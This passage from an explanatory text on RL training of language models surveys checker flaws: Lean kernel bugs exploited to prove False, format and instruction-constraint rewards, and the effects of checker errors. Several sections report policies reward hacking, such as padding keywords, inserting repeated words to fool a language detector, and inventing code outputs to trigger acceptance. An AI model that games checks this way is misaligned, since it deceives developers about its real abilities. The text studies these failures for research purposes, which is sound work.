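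Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a `sorry`-free "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited the kernel's failure to check the types of some parameters of nested data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` on July 28 and that they pushed a fix an hour after his report.

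Exploiting this bug also worked against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have the bug. However, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Running a second checker therefore helps less against someone who knows the weaknesses of both.

In August, the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. One involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test can fail to recognize a true equality, which is safe. But the kernel also combined stored results, so if it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal even if a direct test would have failed. Its results therefore depended on the order of the tests, and a carefully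 built input could exploit this. The developers changed the kernel to reuse a result only for the exact pair it had tested. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds that nanoda accepted the false proof from another of the three bugs, so independently written checkers can make the same mistake.

All three routes require deliberately constructed input, so the developers consider them a concern only for people who check proofs from untrusted sources. Reinforcement learning is such a case, because every proof comes from the policy. But these exploits are far more intricate than calling `apply?`, so a policy is much less likely to find one by chance, although a policy as capable as the models that found the kernel bugs might not have to rely on chance. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being told to. Loopholes in the surrounding software are probably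 the more immediate risk for training.

Because of the bugs, Lean's developers encouraged people to write more independent checkers, and Breitner counts 36. He also built one, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. It was soon used to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge released on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean.

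The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a day later that the statement is correct, the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several kernels then checked an exported copy of the proof, which contained no code that could interfere with them. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

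Software can run the last three of these checks on any proof, including a rollout in training. The first depended on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Experts have not vetted most AI-written proofs this way. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, noted in mid-November that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on that code.

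## Checking format and explicit instructions

Some checkers test only the form of a response. A program needs no reference answer to check whether a response has a boxed answer, has fewer than 200 words or avoids the letter "e". These checkers rarely make mistakes about the property they test, because counting words and searching for a letter are simple operations. But a response can have the right form and still be wrong or useless, so a policy can earn this reward without doing the task.

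### What form checkers test

| Rule | What the program tests | A bad response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning inside tags | an opening tag, then a closing tag | nonsense between the tags |
| Boxed final answer | a box with something in it | 4/11 in a box, for the dice problem |
| Language consistency | the share of words in the target language | a wrong argument in good English |
| Length limit | the number of words or tokens | a short response that leaves out the answer |
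| Valid JSON in a tool call | the text parses and has the required fields | a calendar entry on the wrong day |
| Forbidden letter | the letter does not occur | an empty response |

A *tool call* is a message from the model that triggers an action in other software, such as adding a calendar entry. Models usually generate it in JSON, a text format for structured data, and a missing bracket can make the whole message unreadable to the software.

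*DeepSeek-R1* describes a prompt that told R1-Zero to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and a format reward that encouraged it to use the reasoning tags. DeepSeek wanted readers to be able to tell the reasoning from the answer. In general, the main practical reason for format rewards is to get the policy to put its answer where the extraction routine looks for it.

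R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

This lowered the model's performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

Length limits also affect the reward, since they can cut off a rollout before its answer. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's rollouts at 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first 8,200 steps. Accuracy and response length both jumped when it then doubled the cap. According to Gupta and Joshi, leaving cut-off responses out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

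### Adding a format score to a correctness score

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek added the format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. The point values and exact test in the pseudocode below are illustrative.

```
def format_reward(response):
    start = response.find(OPENING_TAG)
    end = response.find(CLOSING_TAG)
    if start != -1 and end > start:
        return 1
    return 0

def total_reward(response, reference):
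    return accuracy_reward(response, reference) + format_reward(response)
```

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for the dice problem early in training, when it uses the tags only half the time. The mean total is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.661.

| Rollouts | Accuracy | Format | Total | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, with tags | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.89 |
| 1 correct, without tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.38 |
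| 3 wrong, with tags | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.38 |
| 3 wrong, without tags | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.13 |

The three wrong rollouts with tags get a positive advantage, so the update makes them more likely. This side effect ends once every rollout has the tags, because the format reward then adds the same point to each one and subtracting the mean removes it. After that, the advantages depend only on accuracy.

The language reward does not disappear as easily, because it can take any value between 0 and 1. If all eight rollouts are correct, but seven are entirely in English and the eighth is 95 percent English, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small difference, as it does with partial credit for programs. DeepSeek does not say whether this caused the loss in performance.

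Developers weight correctness and format differently. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a correct answer earns 0.5 and exactly one pair of the expected tags earns another 0.5. The paper calls the format reward crucial in its setting but acknowledges that other studies found it unnecessary. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.3 for any recognizable final answer and 0.2 for the word "Step" or "Therefore". A response with a wrong answer can therefore earn 0.5 by putting the answer in a box and including one of those words. The textbook's pattern for reading the box doesn't allow braces inside it, so a response whose only stated answer is `\boxed{\frac{1}{3}}` would lose both the 1 and the 0.3.

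Strict format rules can do more harm than loose ones. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple format rewards added to the total reward often work best. It also describes a rule that allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from continuing with gibberish. Training with this rule could collapse early, and performance fell substantially.

### How much of a gain is presentation

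Format rewards make progress harder to measure. If a base model ends with "the answer is 1/3" and the evaluation software reads only boxed answers, the model gets no credit even if 1/3 is correct. Training that teaches the model to box its answers will raise its score even if it solves no more problems.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Spurious Rewards* by rewarding format alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and rewarded every response that contained a non-empty box. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points from 49.4, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the gains were 10.3 and 15.3 points. But with OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, only the reward for correct answers produced a significant gain.

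The format reward carried no information about which answers were right, so the 13.8-point gain must come from something the model could already do. A format reward could raise accuracy by changing how the model reasons as well as where it puts the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and it was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent when it did not. Shao and colleagues found that training with uninformative rewards made this habit more common.

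The measured gain from training also depends on the starting score. The 2025 essay *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, compared the results of seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers had reported much lower scores for the untrained models. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting model does under a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues blame answer formats, parsing and sampling settings, although they had to guess at the cause in individual papers.

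Two other experiments suggest that format matters most at the start of training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a format-only reward matched a correctness reward for about 15 steps, but then the format-only model barely improved. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that accuracy closely followed the number of boxed answers in the model's responses. But on some benchmarks, accuracy kept rising after most responses already had a boxed answer, which suggests that the model's reasoning had also improved.

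Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separated the two effects without training anything. This single-author preprint takes the responses of a base model and its trained successor and scores them twice. The first score comes from an answer extractor copied from public code. The second comes from a more flexible extractor that reads an answer either in the box or in a sentence such as "the answer is B". The *format share* is the part of the gain that disappears:

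format share = (gain with the first extractor − gain with the second) / gain with the first extractor

On 500 school science questions, training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 30.6 points when measured with a box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points when measured with the flexible extractor on the same responses. The format share of the gain was therefore 68 percent. Lyu repeated this comparison for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the box-only extractor and 4.0 points with the flexible one, a format share of 82 percent. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the share was 77 percent.

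The 82 percent figure applies to a narrow set of cases. Lyu wrote the prompts and paired the extractors with the tests, so the figure does not show how much of any published gain is due to format. All four trained models come from one research group. On a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, format accounted for only 2 percent of the gain, because the base model already boxed its answers when prompted to. The measured gain also depends on the extractor, and was only 1.0 point on the same 500 science questions with one that accepts option letters anywhere in the text.

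Lyu's mathematics results make it less likely that missing boxes explain most of the 13.8-point gain in *Spurious Rewards*. On MATH-500 and a set of school-level word problems, 96 to 97 percent of the readable answers were in a box both before and after training, and the format gain was close to zero. These percentages leave out responses without a readable answer, so a format reward might still help a model that often fails to state one.

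### From trained constraints to new ones

Users often attach explicit constraints to a request, such as a word limit, and a short program can check many of them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of roughly 500 prompts that covers 25 types of constraint, with instructions such as "write in more than 400 words". Developers soon began to train on the same types of constraint. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80 percent on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters.

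With a fixed list of constraints, researchers can test how far training carries over to constraints left out of the reward. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new types of constraint for testing and another 29 for training, each with its own checking function. One test constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. They attached the test constraints to 300 user requests held out of training, and people checked that each combination made sense. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, strong models at the time, scored below 50 percent on the resulting benchmark, IFBench.

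Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on their 29 new constraint types and the 25 from IFEval. They added several constraints to each request, avoided contradictory combinations and summed the rewards for the constraints the response satisfied. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The last column shows the results with an added reward model, described below.

| Benchmark | Before training | Constraint reward | With a reward model |
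|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (trained types) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench (unseen types) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answer quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | 84.3 | 83.2 | – |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 | – |

Training carried over only partly to new constraints. It removed 59 percent of the model's failures on IFEval and 26 percent of those on IFBench. The unseen constraints in IFBench are also harder, so their newness does not explain all of the difference. The largest gain on IFBench was in rules about individual words, where the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1 percent.

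More varied training helped in several ways:

- Training with up to five or six constraints per request worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval never combines more than three and IFBench never more than two.
- Adding more of IFEval's types to the 29 new ones raised the IFEval score but affected IFBench less. Pyatkin and colleagues still conclude that a larger and more varied set improves generalization.
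- A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on the tested range. A wider range that included the tested values worked as well as the tested range, and often better.
- Leaving out all constraints on length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most, while leaving out those on capital letters or format barely changed it.

The second and third results suggest that the policy partly learns the particular rules and numbers it practises. A comparison of training methods also suggests this. With the same prompts and checkers, GRPO scored 89.7 percent on IFEval, while direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, scored 79.7 percent. On IFBench, GRPO led by only 1.3 points, or about four of the 300 prompts.

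The benchmarks also share gaps in their coverage. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how several later datasets extend the same family of constraints. MathIF's 15 constraint types, for example, apply IFEval-style rules to mathematical problems. *LIFT* (2026) notes that IFBench doesn't test whether a response includes particular content, and that its rules apply only to the whole response. According to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), most such benchmarks focus on English. Developers still train on the constraints that are easiest to check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, for example, concentrates on length limits, templates and keywords.

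### What constraint rewards do to the answer

When only constraints were rewarded, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one case, Pyatkin and colleagues asked a trained model how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize its profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Each checker worked correctly, but it tested only its own constraint.

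To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the response as a whole. A response that satisfied at least one constraint gained a point if its score was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, but IFBench fell to 30. They describe the resulting model as only slightly worse at following instructions, yet it kept less than a quarter of the gain on unseen constraints. That model had trained for only 1,100 steps, so the reward model may not have caused the whole difference.

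Current models have the same problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how well responses to IFBench answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which was rated 9.33 out of 10. When the same request required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which was rated 2.00 but received full credit from IFBench.

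Yoon and colleagues then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, using the data from Pyatkin and colleagues. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with all constraints satisfied rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Some loss is unavoidable, because a recipe that never repeats a word, for example, will be a poor one. But ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training, which the constraints alone cannot easily explain. Language models produced all the ratings, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

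Their remedy, CALIF, uses the model as it was before this training. It calculates the average log-probability that the old model assigns to the words of each response when given the request without the constraints. It then compares this average with the averages for two of the old model's own responses, one written with the constraints and one without. A response whose average falls between those two gets a small bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint. A response with an average below both gets only the constraint reward, and one with an average above both gets no reward.

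The upper limit prevents a different exploit. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded high probability, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

With CALIF, the models preserved quality, with an average rating of 4.59, and satisfied all constraints on 34.6 percent of prompts. This improvement in constraint satisfaction was less than half of that from the plain constraint reward. CALIF generalized better to three benchmarks with broader requirements, where it improved 40 of 45 scores, compared with 14 for the plain reward. The plain reward beat CALIF on only four scores, all for following format instructions, the skill closest to the training constraints.

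Where a reference answer exists, a simpler safeguard is to check the answer as well as the constraints. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) evaluates models on MathIF and gives credit only if a response satisfies every constraint and solves the problem. The list of keywords for the flower shop would get no credit under this rule. The check is harder to apply to a recipe or a summary, which usually has no single answer to compare with.

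## What checker errors do to training

How a checker's errors affect training depends mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Random errors weaken the reward signal, which usually slows learning. False positives that the policy can trigger may halt its progress or train it to give wrong answers almost every time. An error rate measured before training does not predict which of these will happen.

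### How random errors weaken the signal

Let f be the false positive rate and n the false negative rate, so that a wrong attempt earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − n. If the true reward is 0 for a wrong attempt and 1 for a correct one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = f + (1 − f − n) × true reward

The factor 1 − f − n is Youden's J. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If a share s of the rollouts is correct, that average is f + J × s, and the subtraction leaves

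expected reward − average = J × (true reward − s)

The false positive rate f cancels because it adds the same amount to every rollout's expected reward. The result is what a perfect checker would give, multiplied by J. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that accepts wrong and correct attempts equally often has a J of 0. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

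The table compares two checkers with the same J and opposite errors. The strict checker rejects 70 percent of correct attempts and accepts no wrong ones. The lenient checker accepts every correct attempt and 70 percent of wrong ones. The policy gets one attempt in eight right.

| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| f and n | 0 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0 |
| J | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average reward of a correct attempt | 0.30 | 1.00 |
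| Average reward of a wrong attempt | 0 | 0.70 |
| Average reward overall | 0.0375 | 0.7375 |
| Correct attempt minus the average | +0.2625 | +0.2625 |
| Wrong attempt minus the average | −0.0375 | −0.0375 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.19 | 0.44 |

After GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, the two checkers produce the same training signal. The signals differ again once GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smaller for the strict checker because nearly all its rewards are 0.

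In these formulas, f is the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and n is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi quote error figures for the MATH-500 benchmark from Cai and colleagues, but these appear to be shares of all responses, so they cannot give J directly. For the language-model checker, the figures are 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives. Using them as f and n would give a J of 0.50. If they are shares of all responses and 60 percent of the responses were correct, f would be 84 percent, n would be 27 percent, and J would be −0.11.

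### Where learning reverses

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues used J to predict the course of training. They treat each problem separately and let p be the probability that the policy answers it wrongly. With very large groups and small updates, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so p falls towards 0 if J is positive, however weak the signal, and rises towards 1 if J is negative. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving. Random errors that leave J positive should therefore change the speed of learning but not its end point. Rad and colleagues estimate that a checker with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

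They tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. They ran each program against unit tests, treated the result as the truth, and flipped it at random to reach a chosen f and n. They trained each configuration five times for 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the original model. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, where the model scored about 12.8 percent before this training.

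| J | f | n | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as predicted. The drop at J = −0.1 is surprisingly large, since training at J = 0.7 gained only 5.8 points in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write responses that exceed the length limit. The software gives these a reward of 0, which adds false negatives and lowers J further. The noisy runs were still behind when the experiment ended, so it is not confirmed that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training.

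The two rows with a J of 0.3 have the same errors as the strict and lenient checkers above. The strict one gained 3.2 points and the lenient one 1.8, so false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result that the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² when the checker has no false negatives, but only 1/t when it has some. But that result favours the lenient checker, which has no false negatives.

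The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, explains the outcome better. In the theory, the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J / σ. When the policy gets one attempt in eight right and groups are very large, this gap is 1.58 for the strict checker and 0.68 for the lenient one. In groups of eight, the strict checker accepts nothing about 74 percent of the time, and the gaps shrink to 0.75 and 0.60. Once the policy gets more than half its attempts right, the lenient checker has the larger gap, because it then accepts almost everything and each rejected attempt gets a large negative advantage. The policy in this experiment solved far fewer than half of the problems, so its result does not establish a general rule about false positives.

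Egashira and colleagues also compared the two kinds of random error at equal J on arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted half of the wrong answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 82.2 percent and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 reached 87.4 percent. When it rejected half of the correct answers, Qwen3 reached 84.1 percent and OLMo3 reached 80.0 percent. False positives therefore hurt Qwen3 more than false negatives did, while the reverse was true for OLMo3.

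### How much random error training tolerates

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) examined how the arrangement of random errors affects training. The researchers trained models on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three tests, and set the reward to the share of tests passed. They flipped test results with probability p, so f and n both equaled p and J was 1 − 2p, and they drew new flips each time training returned to a problem.

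In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, each error reversed all the test results for a group of rollouts. Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations with a perfect checker. Its score stayed within 1 point (0.01) of that with up to 20 percent of groups reversed, was 2 points lower at 30 percent, and dropped substantially at 40 percent. With only 90 validation problems, these estimates are imprecise. At 20 percent, the 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The researchers state that their results do not establish a general tolerance threshold.

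Whole-group errors are unusually mild. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If two of eight rollouts are correct, their advantages change from +1.73 to −1.73, and those of the wrong rollouts change from −0.58 to +0.58. At p = 0.1, this happens in one group in ten, so the average update keeps the right direction but is only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct size.

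Errors that occur separately on each rollout have the same J but did more harm to training. The table shows the average reward at the last checkpoint with p = 0.1.

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (perfect checker) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
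| One test result for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

When every program in a group fails every test, the rewards are all 0 and the group contributes no update. If an error reverses the whole group, the rewards all become 1 and there is still no update. But if errors affect each of eight rollouts independently with a probability of 10 percent, at least one wrong program earns a reward in 57 percent of such groups. If only one program is accepted, it gets an advantage of +2.65. These advantages fall on random programs and should cancel out over many groups, but they make each update noisier. The measured differences are tentative because several configurations had only one or two runs.

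The choice of score also affects how tolerant of checker errors training appears. With 40 percent of groups reversed, the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved in one attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent, but the share solved within 16 attempts matched the clean run's. In a small test on graduate-level science questions, the best score was about 0.60 whether the error rate was 0, 5 or 30 percent, up from 0.54 before training. Each setting was run only once.

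*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reported even greater tolerance. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv's team flipped the rewards for 40 percent of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B with PPO. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent without flips. When they flipped 50 percent, where J is 0, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30 percent, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

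Random errors can also cause lasting losses in models that do learn. With random errors, OLMo3 scored 80.0 percent after 500 steps, 13.5 points below its score with a perfect checker. Egashira and colleagues classify random errors as only delaying training, but the delay would be a loss for a developer with a fixed budget. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That experiment omitted the usual clipping of updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

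### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows f and n, the training software can adjust for them. Cai and colleagues derived two methods. The *backward correction* solves the formula for expected reward to estimate the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − f) / (1 − f − n)

If a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong attempts (false positives) and rejects 20 percent of correct ones (false negatives), the corrected reward is (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 for an accepted attempt and (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ −0.14 for a rejected one. These rewards average exactly 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones.

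The *forward correction* leaves the reward unchanged and instead changes the weight of each attempt in the update. An accepted attempt gets weight n and a rejected attempt gets n − 1, where n is the false negative rate. The correction therefore needs only that rate, which is easier to estimate.

| Observed verdict or true status | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | +1.29 | +0.2 |
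| Rejected | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average over correct attempts | 1 | 0 |
| Average over wrong attempts | 0 | −0.7 |

On average, the forward correction gives correct attempts a weight of zero and wrong ones a weight of −J. This pushes the policy in the same direction as a perfect checker would, because making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely.

Both corrections only rescale the reward and add a constant, so GRPO's usual normalization, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalization and use the corrected values directly as advantages.

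Skipping group normalization makes any improvement harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that, in the simplest form of the theory, adding a constant to every reward does not change the average update. The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant, so its benefit must come from practical details such as clipping and finite samples. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. A run with uncorrected rewards and no group normalization would help separate these effects, but the main experiment with artificial errors does not include one among its five variants.

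For natural errors, Cai and colleagues estimate n during training by having TinyV, the small judge described earlier, review a random sample of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 300. If TinyV reviews 30 of the rejected answers and finds 4 correct, about 40 of the 300 are probably correct, and n is about 40 / 140, or 29 percent. This estimate assumes that TinyV is right and that the checker accepted no wrong answers.

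Across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, this method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the rule-based checker alone. Simply rewarding the answers that TinyV recovered led to lower scores than using the rule-based checker for three of the four models. That result conflicts with the gains Xu and colleagues reported for TinyV, and the reason is not clear from the experiment.

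Both corrections also helped when Cai and colleagues made the errors depend on the answer's format. Their artificial checker accepted 20 percent of wrong answers. It rejected 5 percent of correct answers in common formats and 45 percent in unusual ones. Uncorrected training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, while training with the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent, respectively. The uncorrected model got worse even though J was at least 0.35 for every format, so a positive J does not guarantee improvement when errors depend on the response.

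The backward correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small. With f at 0.3 and n at 0.5, J is 0.2, and the corrected rewards are 3.5 and −1.5. A few wrong verdicts can then dominate an update. Overestimating the error rates causes the same problem because it makes the estimate of J too small. The forward correction does not divide by J and was much less sensitive to a wrong estimate of n.

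Neither method can identify which verdicts are wrong, so the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers. Cai and colleagues also show that if a stock phrase makes the checker more likely to accept an answer, a bias remains that depends on how strongly the phrase is associated with the update. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can exploit.

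### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied such false positives using arithmetic, where a program can always compute the correct answer. A typical problem is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. They set the difficulty so that both models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, started at about 20 percent accuracy and reached about 90 percent when trained with a perfect checker. They then planted one error at a time in the checker and trained the models with DAPO for 500 steps, using four rollouts for each of 64 problems per step. At every step, they recorded both the flawed checker's reward and the true reward.

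Besides normal learning, training had three outcomes. In a *delay*, the true reward lags behind clean training but later reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then settles at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, often to almost zero. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each model solved in one attempt after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
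|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | normal learning |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

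Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected answers containing a backslash followed by a square bracket, a formula marker that was the most common formatting pattern in clean training, the policy stopped writing it and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3 continued in English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify the text. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay. A policy cannot avoid the errors if the checker rejects every answer in some subject, and training then teaches it nothing about that subject.

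False positives for approximate answers caused a plateau. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the checker accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6 for the problem above. Getting that close is easier than getting every digit right, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so f had risen almost to 1 and J had fallen almost to 0. Nearly all rollouts then earned the same reward, which left GRPO-style training with few reward differences to learn from.

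Egashira and colleagues found that halving the range of answers a checker accepts made training worse. Their narrower checker accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct one, for example from 79.637 to 87.6. This range contains fewer wrong answers, so the initial false positive rate was lower, but both models ended up with lower true rewards than with the full range, and OLMo3 did especially badly. This is probably because a one-sided range rewards guesses that are off in one direction, so the checker's errors keep pushing the policy that way. Choosing between the two checkers by their initial error rates would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

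### Why one word is worse than another

Both trigger words guarantee acceptance, but the policies rewarded for them solved problems differently. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" began its responses with that word and then usually did the arithmetic correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that was never run and then made up an output. For the problem above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

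The sign of J cannot explain the collapse. A checker that accepts every response containing a certain word never rejects a correct answer, so J cannot fall below 0. But the word earns a reward even on problems the policy cannot solve, so training reinforces the word and the habits that come with it across all problems. If those habits include inventing results, the policy loses the ability to calculate.

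Egashira and colleagues measure this association with *conditional advantage*. For a trigger t, it is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to the responses containing t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here A*(y) is the advantage of response y under a perfect checker. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so each correct one has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If a phrase appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1) / 4 = +0.5. If the phrase appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −0.5.

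They used three-word phrases as triggers to test whether this number predicts the outcome. They selected phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of 10,240 responses by the untrained OLMo3. They trained one model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for a quarter of the 119 phrases with a negative one. The table shows four typical cases.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
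|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were less common at first, because they spread along with the correct solutions they appeared in. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage had opposite effects depending on their frequency. The policy dropped "let me verify" and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. With "reason step by", it ended up repeating the prompt's instructions, which contain that phrase, without giving an answer.

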